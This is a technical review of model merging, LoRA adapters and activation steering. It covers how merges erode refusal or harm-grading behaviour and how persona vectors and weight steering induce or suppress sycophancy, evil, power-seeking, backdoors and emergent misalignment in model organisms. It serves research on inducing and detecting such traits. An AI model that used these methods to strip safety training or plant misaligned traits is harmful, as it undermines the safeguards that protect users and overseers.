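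The vectors also worked in other models derived from the same Llama model. A model fine-tuned to role-play as Beethoven scored 2.4 for extraversion, and adding the high-extraversion vector raised this to 3.9. The same vector, trained on English dialogues, raised extraversion from 3.15 to 4.44 in a Korean model and from 2.25 to 3.75 in a Chinese one. The low-extraversion vector lowered these two models' original scores only slightly, to 3.00 and 2.13. In the Beethoven and Korean merges, Sun and colleagues gave the personality vector a coefficient of 1.4 and the model's own fine-tuning only 0.6, which favored the new trait.

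### Refusing harmful requests and grading them

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two models trained for seemingly related safety behaviors. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google chat model, on about 9,000 medical prompts from the CARES dataset to grade each prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 3. They fine-tuned a second copy on 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise. They then merged the two copies with equal weights using four methods, including SLERP, which moves between two models along an arc instead of a straight line.

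| Model | Harm level graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading fine-tune | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Every merge kept most of the refusals but lost most of the grading. SLERP gave almost the same result as the plain average because the two sets of weights were so nearly parallel that the merging software interpolated along a straight line instead of an arc.

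The cosine between the two task vectors was only 0.011, so they did not point in opposite directions. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse to the vectors' difference in length. In every layer, the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector, probably because its fine-tune had about 29 times as many training steps. TIES resolved 73.5% of the sign conflicts in favor of the refusal vector.

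Length convincingly explains the TIES results, but less so those of the plain average, which never discards the smaller change. By the interference formula above, a vector 4.5 times as long with a cosine of 0.011 should have only about 5% as much effect on the grading task as the grading vector itself, which is far too little to explain a fall from 77% to 13%.

The formula more likely fails because the two tasks share their inputs. Weight disentanglement assumes that each vector affects a separate set of prompts. Here, one fine-tune taught the model to refuse harmful prompts and the other taught it to answer them with a number, and a merged model can't do both. The cosine doesn't detect this conflict because it compares changes in the weights, not the answers they produce.

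The grading scores also suggest that the merged models often gave no grade at all, because every merge scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four levels. A model that refuses when it should give a number gets no credit, even if it can still tell a mild request from a dangerous one. The experiment therefore shows that the merged models lost the grading behavior, but it is less clear whether they also lost the ability to recognize how dangerous a request is.

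To test whether training length mattered, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. The share of large weight changes fell about fortyfold. Grading accuracy did not recover under the plain average (10.5%) or TIES (0.4%). Under DARE with TIES, grading accuracy rose to 20.0% and refusals fell to 29.2%. Training length therefore affects which behavior dominates, but no merge kept both. The retrained model was also weaker before merging, refusing 77% of jailbreaks, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

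Examining the merged models' internals did not explain which behaviors survived. Choudhary and colleagues identified which of the model's 104 attention heads (the units that make up its attention layers) each behavior needed. DARE with TIES preserved only 5 of the 17 heads needed only for refusal, yet it had the highest refusal rate of any merge. It preserved 18 of the 30 heads needed only for grading, but the grading behavior disappeared.

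They suggest scaling the two vectors to equal length before merging, much as Wu and colleagues did with safety vectors. Varying the weights would also help, since equal weighting halves the grading vector, which alone may have reduced accuracy somewhat. The study covers one small model and one pair of tasks. Still, anyone who adds a refusal vector to a model with a subtler trait should test that trait afterwards, because a high refusal score doesn't show whether it survived.

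### Does one unsafe parent spoil a merge?

Merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result, according to Choudhary and colleagues' summary of a 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues subtitled "One bad model spoils the bunch". But when Farn and colleagues merged fine-tuned models with the aligned models they came from, the result was usually safer than the fine-tuned parent. It is harder to say how much of an unsafe parent a merge can contain before its safety suffers.

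In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged finished chat models with the pretrained models they came from. They gave the chat model weight λ and the base model weight 1 − λ, and tested a range of values for λ.

A base model has had little or no safety training, though it isn't malicious. The purpose of mixing it with the chat model was to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On a hard general-knowledge test, Gemma-3-12B's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 before chat training and 0.53 after it. An even mixture of the two models reduced the gap to 0.27 and scored 44.1%, compared with 39.8% for the chat model and 42.4% for the base model.

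Averaging preserved safety less well. The table shows Gemma-3-12B's score on ToxiGen, where higher is safer, and its accuracy at following precise instructions.

| Model | ToxiGen safety score | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model (λ = 1) | 86.4 | 77.1% |
| λ = 0.9 | 58.2 | 76.2% |
| λ = 0.7 | 54.6 | 55.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 43.3 | 47.5% |
| Base model (λ = 0) | 43.2 | 19.4% |

Giving the base model a tenth of the weight in the merge removed about two-thirds of the safety gained from chat training, but lowered instruction following by less than a point. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same mixture reduced the safety score from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the base model's 60.3. A merge can therefore lose a safety trait at a coefficient that preserves a skill, and a developer who tested only the skill would miss the loss.

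Gemma's ToxiGen score was almost exactly 43.2 for every mixture from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5, even as the model improved greatly at following instructions. That looks more like a floor in the test than a constant level of toxicity. The sudden drop between λ = 1 and λ = 0.9 is informative, but its size may not reflect how much more toxic the model's ordinary writing became. Scores on questions about hazardous knowledge, such as how to make weapons, varied by only a few points throughout.

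Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that merging adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model, and they say no merge was less safe than its base. The Qwen scores slightly contradict the second claim. The argument also concerns what a malicious user could obtain, whereas a developer who deploys the merged model cares how it compares with the chat model it replaces. Every mixture did worse than the chat model on ToxiGen.

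They also tried coefficients above 1, which exaggerate the effects of chat training. Instruction following fell from 75.4% at λ = 1.1 to 10.3% at λ = 2. Scaling personality vectors by 2.0 caused no similar problem. Chat training presumably changes the weights far more than fine-tuning on 10,000 dialogues does, so doubling that change goes well beyond the range where reasoning about small edits applies.

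One bad parent does not always ruin a merge. Farn and colleagues' results show that an aligned parent can dominate, and in the Gemma-3-1B experiment the cautious behavior prevailed over the other one. But the sweep shows that safety need not fall in proportion to the unsafe parent's share, so a small share does not guarantee a small effect.

### Facts in separate adapters

A merged model may keep the behavior of each parent but fail to combine them. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether a model can reason with two facts learned in different adapters. They trained one LoRA adapter on who is married to whom (for instance, Zint's spouse is Frosk) and another on where people live (Frosk lives in London). They then asked the merged model where Zint's spouse lives.

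Combining the adapters almost never worked. In models with 3 to 70 billion weights, accuracy stayed below 10%, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The methods tested were averaging the adapters and Arrow, which keeps them separate and chooses between them for each token.

They explain the failure with a proof for a simplified network with a single layer. Suppose an adapter changes the answer to one prompt from "old" to "new", and let k be the layer's activation for that prompt. The smallest update that does this is

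ΔW = (new − old)kᵀ / |k|²

where "new" and "old" stand for the output vectors of the two answers. On another prompt with activation h, the adapter adds (k·h / |k|²)(new − old), so its effect depends only on how much h resembles k. A question about where Zint's spouse lives resembles the training prompts of both adapters, and the output is a blend of their two answers. Nothing takes the first adapter's answer, Frosk, and looks it up in the second. A real model has many layers and could in principle do this in sequence, so the proof does not rule it out there, but the experiments suggest that it rarely happens without suitable training.

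Chen and colleagues raised accuracy on the real task to between 73.5% and 95.1%, depending on the model, by adding examples to both adapters' training data that used invented names and showed the two steps worked out in full. With the same examples but no worked steps, accuracy was between 1% and 11.8%, and adding the worked examples to just one adapter's data gave at most 35.3%. Worked examples of other combinations of relationships, such as where somebody's spouse studied, still brought accuracy to between 43.1% and 92.2%. So both adapters needed training on the pattern of reasoning, but not on the particular combination of facts.

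Merging can also damage reasoning the model already had. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model specialized in mathematics solved 68% of a set of hard word problems. After Chen and colleagues averaged in two adapters trained on easier versions of the same problems, it solved 34%. The researchers suspect the adapters' plain-language solutions suppressed the model's tendency to work with code.

Character traits may be easier to merge than facts, because developers often want a blend. An answer can be somewhat friendlier and somewhat more cautious without either trait using the other's output. A conditional trait, such as flattering only experts, requires one behavior to depend on another. Adding an adapter that teaches a model to recognize experts to one that teaches it to flatter will probably give a model that does some of both, so a researcher who wants the conditional trait would do better to train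 it directly.

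## How is a weight edit related to a change in activations?

A weight edit and a steering vector both change the model's activations, but the weight edit's shift depends on the prompt, while the steering vector adds the same shift every time. A first-order approximation converts a small weight edit into a steering vector. The two can also be more alike in practice than this difference suggests, because most of what a LoRA adapter learns about a simple trait is a shift common to all prompts.

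### One layer

A linear layer receives an activation vector h and computes Wh + b, where the bias b is a list of constants that the layer adds to every input. Changing the weights from W to W + mΔW, with m as the scaling coefficient, changes the output by

(W + mΔW)h + b − (Wh + b) = mΔWh

This shift contains h, so it differs from input to input. Steering the layer's output with a fixed vector Δb gives

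Wh + b + mΔb = Wh + (b + mΔb)

which is what the layer would compute if its bias had changed by mΔb. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put the two together as

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

LoRA changes only the first bracket, steering changes only the second, and ordinary fine-tuning of a layer can change both.

Here is the difference for a layer with two inputs and two outputs, where ΔW = [[0.2, 0], [0, 0]], m = 1 and the steering vector is (0.2, 0).

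| Input h | Shift from the weight edit | Shift from steering |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| (0, 3) | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| (−1, 3) | (−0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0) |

Suppose that the first entry of h is positive when the user has stated an opinion and negative otherwise, and that raising the first output makes the model more agreeable. The weight edit then makes the model more agreeable toward users who have stated an opinion and less agreeable toward those who haven't, while the steering vector makes it more agreeable toward everyone.

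The weight edit in this example still moves the output along a single line, because ΔW has rank 1. Every rank-1 LoRA adapter does this. Its matrix B is a single column, so BAh is that column multiplied by the number Ah, and the input changes only the size and sign of the shift. A rank-8 adapter can combine eight directions differently for each input.

Many language models have no bias terms to change. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) lists the biases of 18 models and finds none in 13 of them. In most of these models, a developer could make steering permanent by adding a bias to the last matrix of a block, though standard software might not load the modified model.

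### The best fixed substitute

If a fixed vector has to stand in for a weight edit, the obvious choice is the average shift. Over a set of inputs with mean μ, the vector with the smallest average squared error is ΔWμ, and the edit splits exactly into

ΔWh = ΔWμ + ΔW(h − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, and the second averages to zero. How much the second term matters depends on how much the inputs vary. With the ΔW above and the inputs (1.1, 3) and (0.9, 3), the shifts are (0.22, 0) and (0.18, 0), and the fixed vector (0.2, 0) approximates both well. With (1, 3) and (−1, 3), the average shift is zero, so the best fixed vector is zero and adding it has no effect.

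Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, use the same averaging argument to explain why steering vectors work. They run a model with and without an instruction in the prompt and record how the instruction changes the output of each attention layer at each token. The single vector that best reproduces these changes is their mean, and researchers already compute steering vectors in a similar way.

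They also go in the other direction, from activations back to weights. A mean misses whatever varies between tokens, so they fit a weight change to capture it. Let aᵢ be the attention output at token i without the instruction, and δᵢ the change that the instruction makes there. They look for the matrix M that minimizes

Σ |Maᵢ − Wδᵢ|²

and the solution is M = (Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹, a sum of rank-1 updates multiplied by a correction for how the inputs are spread.

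They wrote both the vector and the matrix into Gemma 3 1B and removed the instruction from the prompt. When the instruction was to rewrite toxic sentences, the edited model's output was toxic 6.2% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model with the instruction. The input sentences were toxic 90.5% of the time. The edited model's rewrites were somewhat less similar to the reference answers than the original model's (62.2 against 68.1). An instruction to name a country's capital transferred much less well, and accuracy fell from 79.0% to 47.6%. These scores do not separate the contributions of the vector and the matrix.

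### From one layer to a whole network

An edit usually changes many layers, and each layer passes its changed output through nonlinear functions to the next. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, deal with this by treating a hidden layer's activation as a function of the scaling coefficients. Suppose there are n adapters with coefficients s = (s₁, …, sₙ), and let h(x, s) be the activation at some layer for prompt x. A Taylor expansion around s = 0 gives

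h(x, s) = h(x, 0) + J(x)s + r(x, s)

The matrix J(x) has one column per adapter. Column k is the rate at which the activation changes as the k-th coefficient rises from zero. By the chain rule, this rate is the activation's sensitivity to each edited weight times adapter k's change to that weight, summed over all edited weights. This is the same small-edit approximation, τ·∇f(x), applied to a hidden layer instead of the model's output. The remainder r contains everything that is not linear in s.

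J(x)s looks like a steering vector except that it depends on the prompt. Kunda and colleagues therefore average J over M sample prompts:

A = (1/M) Σ J(xᵢ)

As in the single-layer case, the average is the fixed matrix with the smallest squared error. Its k-th column is the steering vector for the k-th behavior, and the product *As* is the steering vector for a mixture of behaviors. A single set of adapters therefore provides steering vectors for every layer after the first edit, and these vectors combine by addition.

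The approximation has two sources of error. Leaving out the remainder costs at most

|r(x, s)| ≤ ½ |s|² Σᵢ max ‖Hᵢ‖

where Hᵢ is the Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, of the i-th entry of h with respect to the coefficients, and the maximum is over the straight path from 0 to s. Replacing J(x) by its average adds an error whose mean square is at most L²Q²/2. Here L is the largest distance between any two inputs in the sample, and Q is the fastest rate at which J changes as the input changes. Q also consists of second derivatives, so a network with little curvature keeps both errors small.

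A network with two layers and one number in each makes both errors visible. Each layer multiplies its input by 1, and an adapter raises the multipliers to 1.2 and 1.3. At coefficient s, the output is

(1 + 0.2s)(1 + 0.3s)x = x + 0.5sx + 0.06s²x

First-order steering keeps 0.5sx and drops the last term, which is about a tenth of the total change at s = 1 and more than a quarter at s = 3. The rate 0.5x also depends on the input x. For the inputs 1 and 2, the rates are 0.5 and 1, so the averaged steering vector is 0.75, which is too strong for the first input and too weak for the second. For the inputs 1 and −1, the rates are 0.5 and −0.5, so the averaged steering vector is zero.

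The approximation fails when the coefficients are large, or when edits in different layers strongly change each other's effects. It also fails when different prompts need different shifts, as in the example of a model that agrees only with users who state an opinion. With several adapters, the remainder includes terms in s₁s₂, which can also disrupt weight disentanglement when the adapters are merged.

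Computing the Hessian of a real model takes a lot of computation. Kunda and colleagues use estimates that take less in a merging method called HeRD-Merging, which adds a correction matrix for each combination of adapters and sizes the corrections partly to keep curvature low. On three harmless writing styles, their vectors steered better on average than those of earlier methods but less reliably than the merged adapters. They also show that any smooth merging method whose first derivatives at zero are the original task vectors has the same first-order term as plain addition, so for small enough coefficients such methods can hardly differ from task arithmetic.

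### What steering can copy from fine-tuning

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask where in the network a change of activations can best imitate fine-tuning. Each block of a language model contains an attention layer and then a small network called an MLP. A skip connection carries the activation past each of them, and their outputs are added to it. In most current models the MLP computes

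W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

where φ is a simple nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Write u for the vector in the outer brackets.

To first order, a small shift Δh in the MLP's input contributes W_gΔh and W_uΔh where small changes to its weight matrices contribute ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h. The weight changes also produce the term ΔW_d u, which steering the MLP's output can supply but steering its input can't. A single Δh usually can't match the other two terms exactly, because it would have to satisfy W_gΔh = ΔW_g h and W_uΔh = ΔW_u h at the same time.

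Even steering the MLP's output is too narrow, because fine-tuning also changes the attention layers. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40 to 70% as large as the whole block's output. Adila and colleagues therefore steer at the end of the block in every layer, after the skip connection.

The main method replaces the activation h with h + W₂φ(W₁h), where W₁ and W₂ are thin trained matrices. The shift depends on h, so this "steering" is more like a LoRA adapter than a persona vector. On six reasoning and question-answering benchmarks and four models, it came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average while training at most 0.04% as many parameters. A version with one fixed vector per layer, which is steering in the usual sense, fell 1.7 to 4.7 points short of full fine-tuning.

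Adila and colleagues also prove that weight edits and activation steering are not interchangeable. Take a simplified block that outputs x + W₂F(x), where F is a fixed nonlinear function. Editing W₂ changes only the second term, because the skip connection passes x through unchanged. Linear steering after the block multiplies the whole sum. If x is a single number, W₂ = 1 and F(x) is the larger of x and 0, then fine-tuning can produce x + αF(x) and steering can produce β(x + F(x)). Neither alone can produce 2x + F(x), but combining them with β = 2 and α = ½ can. The proof holds F fixed, so editing the weights inside F might avoid this limit. They also warn that their first-order link may not hold when the changes are large.

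### How traits respond to the coefficient

Xu and colleagues' formula for a single layer is an identity, so it needs no experiment. They tested whether weight edits, LoRA adapters and steering vectors behave alike as the coefficient grows. They edited one layer each of Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using data on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts.

For each question they had two reference answers, one that shows the trait and one that shows the opposite. If the model gives these answers the probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

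preference = log(P₊/P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋)/(1 − P₊ − P₋))

For example, probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 give a preference of 1.10 and a utility of −3.18. Preference measures how strongly the model favors the trait. Utility is meant to measure whether the model can still give a sensible answer, but it would also fall if the model began phrasing good answers differently.

The curves had similar shapes for all three kinds of edit. Preference rose almost linearly for small coefficients, then leveled off. Utility was highest near a coefficient of zero and declined in both directions. One would expect a first-order approximation to hold in the nearly linear part of the preference curve.

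Xu and colleagues explain the rest of the curve with the idea that a model's activations normally stay near a small region of the possible values, and that later layers cannot interpret activations far outside it. They model this with a factor D(m) that shrinks as the coefficient moves away from its best value:

preference ≈ (αm + β)D(m) + c

utility ≈ β′D(m) + c′

The curves fit well, with R² (the share of variation that the curve explains) above 0.95 in most settings and 0.83 in the worst. However, D(m) has three adjustable constants for positive coefficients and three more for negative ones, and the preference curve has nine in all, including these six. A curve that flexible can fit many smooth shapes, so the good fit is weak evidence for the explanation. The similarity between the three kinds of edit doesn't depend on the explanation being right.

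*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in broad misbehavior. In Qwen3.5-27B, misalignment scores peaked at a moderate steering strength. They dropped at high strengths because the text became incoherent, and the paper cautions against reading that drop as a return to safe behavior.

### How much of a LoRA adapter is a fixed vector?

In principle, an adapter can shift activations differently for every prompt, but trained adapters may not vary the shift much. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found early evidence of this by studying cases where a fine-tuned model acts on the implications of facts scattered through its training data. In many such cases, LoRA essentially adds a constant steering vector. This held even for a backdoor, where the model is supposed to behave differently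 only when a trigger appears.

Gröger and colleagues tested the idea much more widely. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on 18 models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, with up to 27 billion weights. There were 26 benchmarks:

- 17 tasks with right answers, such as sorting news by topic or answering science questions
- four traits: answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic or in bullet points
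- three transformations: copying the input, returning its last word, and echoing it if a condition holds
- two maps, which are arbitrary rules that the model cannot know in advance: a letter cipher and a lookup table

They split each adapter's effect into ΔWμ and ΔW(h − μ), as above, estimating μ from the last token of prompts not used in training. Then they ran each model with only the shared part, ΔWμ, and again with the shared part removed. The table shows how much of the adapter's improvement over the original model remained.

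| Benchmarks | Shared part only | Shared part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Maps | 74% | 26% |

Across the nine behaviors (traits, transformations and maps), the shared part alone kept 86% on average. In every row except the maps, the two columns add up to more than 100% because the parts overlap in what they can do. Either part alone is enough for most of the improvement on the tasks, but the model depends much more on the shared part for the traits.

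For every trait except bullet points, the score measured how closely the wording matched a reference answer, so it could miss a good answer that was worded differently. The result was even clearer when a language-identification program directly counted the answers in French. By that count, the shared part alone kept 99% of the gain, and removing it left 16%.

Gröger and colleagues also report that the shared part accounts for 89% of the squared size of what the adapters add. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because almost any matrix will shift the activations for different prompts in a similar way if those activations already resemble one another. The cosine between the change on an individual prompt and the average change was 0.84 on the behaviors for trained adapters, but it was 0.66 even for adapters with random weights. The experiments that keep or remove the shared part are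 better evidence because they test what the model does.

In the removal experiments, the researchers measured the shared part at the last token of the prompt but subtracted it at every token. When they subtracted a separate average at the earlier tokens of the task prompts, 84% of the improvement survived instead of 61%. This check covered only the tasks, so the 33% for traits may also exaggerate how much they depend on the shared part.

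One exception was Mistral-7B. On the traits and transformations combined, its adapters kept only 47% of their gain with the shared part alone and 18% without it, so neither part was enough on its own. The result was also weaker when the researchers trained the same matrices in full, without LoRA's limit on rank. In that comparison, the shared part alone kept 69% of the gain on traits with full training and 87% with LoRA, even though it made up more of the fully trained update. A task vector from full fine-tuning may be harder to replace with a steering vector than one from LoRA.

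An adapter's effect also depends on when it is active. On six benchmarks that require written answers, an adapter kept 83% of its gain when it was active only while the model read the prompt, but 12% when it was active only while the model wrote its answer.

### Training the fixed vector directly

If a fixed vector is enough, it should be possible to train one directly. Gröger and colleagues did this with a "shift adapter", which adds one trained vector at the end of each block. It averaged 74.6% accuracy on the 17 tasks, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter had about 43,000 trainable parameters, while the LoRA adapter had 9.2 million.

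This is a better result than Adila and colleagues got from fixed vectors, which fell a few points short of full fine-tuning. The two studies used different benchmarks, but they also tuned differently. Gröger and colleagues chose a learning rate for each model and task, and the best rates for the shift adapter varied by a factor of 1,000, so fixed vectors may be easy to undertrain.

The strength of the vector also matters. On the nine behaviors, the shift adapter kept at least 90% of its gain when the researchers scaled it to between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained length, and at least half between 0.61 and 1.86 times. Turning a trait's vector 26 degrees toward another trait's vector, which gives 0.90 of the first vector plus 0.44 of a perpendicular one, halved the gain. This sensitivity to direction may help explain why several traits are hard to control in one merged model, although an answer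 that mixes two styles will also match the reference wording for either style less well.

### Traits and skills

The contrast between traits and maps suggests that a fixed vector works best for things the model can already do. A chat model can already write French or imitate a pirate, so training only has to make it do so without being asked. A lookup table is new information, and the shared part alone kept 64% of the gain from learning one. It kept 84% of the gain for the cipher, which has a simpler rule.

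A fixed vector can produce some skills, even when they require a different answer for every prompt. Copying the input is such a skill, and the shared part kept 92% of the gain on the transformations. The vector is constant, but later layers process it together with the prompt, so its effect on the answer can vary. It can activate a rule that the model can already follow. The same mechanism could explain the backdoor result, and it means that even a conditional trait, such as agreeing only with users who state an opinion, may not need a conditional edit. The vector's depth presumably matters, since a vector added late has few layers left to process it. In the misalignment experiment on Qwen3.5-27B, steering at layers 24 and 25 caused almost no misalignment.

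This is encouraging for using steering vectors instead of weight edits for sycophancy or malice, which chat models can also act out when prompted. Like Fierro and Roger, Gröger and colleagues made their trait data from the model's own prompted answers. They also trained shift adapters for a larger set of 75 styles, including "sycophantic", defined as fawning and excessive flattery, and all 14 chat models in that experiment could reach this style. But they did not separate the shared part from the rest for that style. Flattering everyone is also a simpler habit than giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees.

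Whether steering succeeds may depend mainly on how researchers find the vector, so when a vector computed from averages fails to induce a trait, a different fixed vector may still work. On the four traits, trained vectors scored 0.45 for adherence to the requested style, while the best of three vectors computed from activations without training scored 0.20. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap on psychopathy in Gemma. With a difference-of-means vector, the model chose the target answer only 53% of the time, up from 50% without steering. With a trained vector it did so 97% of the time, and with a LoRA adapter 100%.

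## Do weight edits induce sycophancy and misalignment better than activation steering?

Weight edits have usually changed traits more reliably than persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. Much of this advantage disappears when researchers train the activation change instead of computing it from averages. Few of the comparisons involve sycophancy or misalignment, and in one that tested harmful requests, steering vectors had a stronger effect than the fine-tuned model they came from.

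### What persona vectors can do

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, with an automated procedure that starts from a description of a trait. According to *Steering at the Source* (2026), the procedure uses five pairs of system prompts, one in each pair to bring out the trait and the other to suppress it, and 20 questions likely to reveal the trait. The model answers the questions under each prompt, which gives the two sets of responses to average. *VSPO* (2026) reports that researchers have used these vectors to monitor changes in a model's personality and to intervene during or after training.

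Persona vectors take little compute to make. A contrastive weight vector can start from the same prompts and answers, but it requires two fine-tuning runs, while a persona vector only requires averaging the model's activations over two sets of answers.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied the same recipe to 50 behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B. They added each vector at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. Vectors made from 200 examples induced misaligned behaviors such as deception, power-seeking and sycophancy about as strongly as a prompt that told the model to take on the trait, with average scores of 71.3 for steering and 69.4 for prompting. For personality traits, the scores were 90.8 and 87.9. Steering did much worse than prompting at imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1), which takes knowledge as well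 as manner.

However, the steered answers were often poor. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and relevance to the question fell from around 80 to 44.0. These averages cover all trials, so if the trials included the strongest settings, the averages exaggerate the damage at a well-chosen setting.

Bas and Novak tried steering coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait scores rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Presumably the text at high strengths is too broken to express any trait. Anyone comparing steering with another method has to tune the strength for each trait, since a bad coefficient can make a good vector look useless. The vector itself is of little use in choosing the strength, as the distance between the two average activations had almost no correlation (−0.05) with how well steering worked.

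It is less clear which traits respond best. In the tests of strength, misaligned behaviors peaked lower than personas such as pirates and vegans, but scored higher in the final comparison with prompting.

Results also differ between models. In an audit of 53 traits, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that evil can be an ordinary persona direction in one model and part of the safety behavior in another, where the standard procedure fails to recover it. A chat model that refuses to act evil presumably produces no evil answers for the procedure to average. Contrastive weight vectors made from prompted answers would have the same problem. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that steering worked most reliably for traits that affect the overall structure and style of a text. Applying more vectors at once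 weakened the traits and made the text less coherent.

### Four direct comparisons

Fierro and Roger compared contrastive weight vectors with persona vectors and with ordinary fine-tuning on the trait examples alone. They tested on questions of a different kind from the narrow training examples.

The sycophancy test questions differed more from the training examples than those in earlier work on activation steering. Persona vectors were surprisingly weak on these questions. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. For example, if a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a reply that praises their knowledge of geography but names Canberra is sycophantic only in tone, while a reply that agrees about Sydney is sycophantic in content.

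The next test used a toy task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, in which the user always proposes an answer. During training the user is always right, so a model can score perfectly either by doing the arithmetic or by repeating the user's answer. During testing the user is always wrong. If the numbers are 12 and 18 and the user proposes 4, a model that learned arithmetic answers 6 and a model that learned to agree answers 4. Fierro and Roger steered the trained model to reduce the effects of this training, and weight steering again worked better than activation steering. This test was about weakening a trait that training may have taught, so it is only indirect evidence about inducing one.

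They also steered models toward evil and gave them multiple-choice questions with ethical and unethical options. When the models had to choose immediately, activation steering carried over less well than weight steering. This may be because a persona vector is an average over written answers, while a direct choice is a single letter that depends on how the model processed the question. Gröger and colleagues' adapters kept most of their effect when active only while the model read the prompt, which fits this explanation.

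When the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, the results depended heavily on the exact format. Overall, activation steering produced more cases than weight edits did in which the reasoning and the final choice disagreed. This is a drawback in a model organism, because researchers can't easily tell whether a model has the intended trait if its reasoning favors the kind option but it picks the cruel one.

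In the last comparison, Fierro and Roger tried to make a model refuse harmful questions phrased as school math problems, even though its training had taught it never to refuse school math. Their only refusal examples were answers to a narrow set of extremely harmful questions. Weight steering based on these examples worked, but activation steering based on the same examples did not. Steering against evil also helped more when done in the weights. But mixing the refusal examples into the training data also generalized surprisingly far, so a developer who controls the training may not need either kind of steering.

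All four results favor weight steering, but Fierro and Roger compared it with only one activation method, persona vectors. They did not try preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning so that the model doesn't learn the trait. Earlier work had sometimes found this more effective than steering afterwards. They measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, which could miss damage to ordinary writing. However, they also put little effort into optimizing weight steering, and they regard their results as a lower bound on what weight arithmetic can do.

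### Changing the answer as well as the tone

Activation steering can change the content of a sycophantic model's answers, at least when the test resembles the training examples. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which takes the mean difference in activations between two sets of answers. They used about 2,000 two-option questions, each with a sycophantic and an honest answer. They then tested the vector on 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model picks one of two options. They asked each question with the options in both orders because Gemma 2 27B strongly favored option A.

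Gemma originally sided with the user 59.7% of the time, and subtracting the vector at one layer lowered that rate by 8.9 percentage points. In Qwen3 32B, the rate fell by 20.9 points, from 84%. The subtraction changed which answers the models chose, but the training questions had the same two-option format as the test questions, so this was an easier test than Fierro and Roger's.

The main purpose of the study was to see whether vectors made for something else would work as well. Kelkar and colleagues took vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate from a public library. Each is the difference between a model's activations when it plays the role and when it acts as its usual assistant. To measure their effect, the researchers used

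log p(answer that agrees with the user) − log p(other answer)

On average, the three critical roles lowered this score 68% as much as CAA did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. But the score can change a lot even when few answers do. In Qwen, the Judge vector lowered it by 1.70, compared with 1.97 for CAA, but reduced the rate of siding with the user by only 4.4 points.

Random vectors, used as a control, had little effect in Gemma. In Qwen, random vectors of the same strength as CAA's lowered the score by 1.10 on average, more than half of CAA's reduction. Some of the apparent success in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. Steering with the Skeptic or Judge vector didn't ruin Qwen's knowledge, since the model still gave the right answer to all 16 factual claims in a small check.

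The study is less informative about inducing sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues expected roles such as Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator to increase it, but in Gemma the average change was only 0.03. Qwen was already so sycophantic that there was little room for an increase, and the Pacifist vector made it repeat itself endlessly. Vectors for cooperative characters may be poorly suited to inducing sycophancy, since a cooperative person can still disagree.

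One of their examples shows the difference between tone and content. When a user argued for John Locke's view of knowledge, the Skeptic vector made Gemma reply that it "must respectfully disagree", but did not change which of the two options Gemma chose on the same question.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear classifiers could detect sycophancy in a model's activations, but the directions they found in the main activations did not work for steering. Steering worked only in a small number of attention heads in the middle layers.

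### One layer or many

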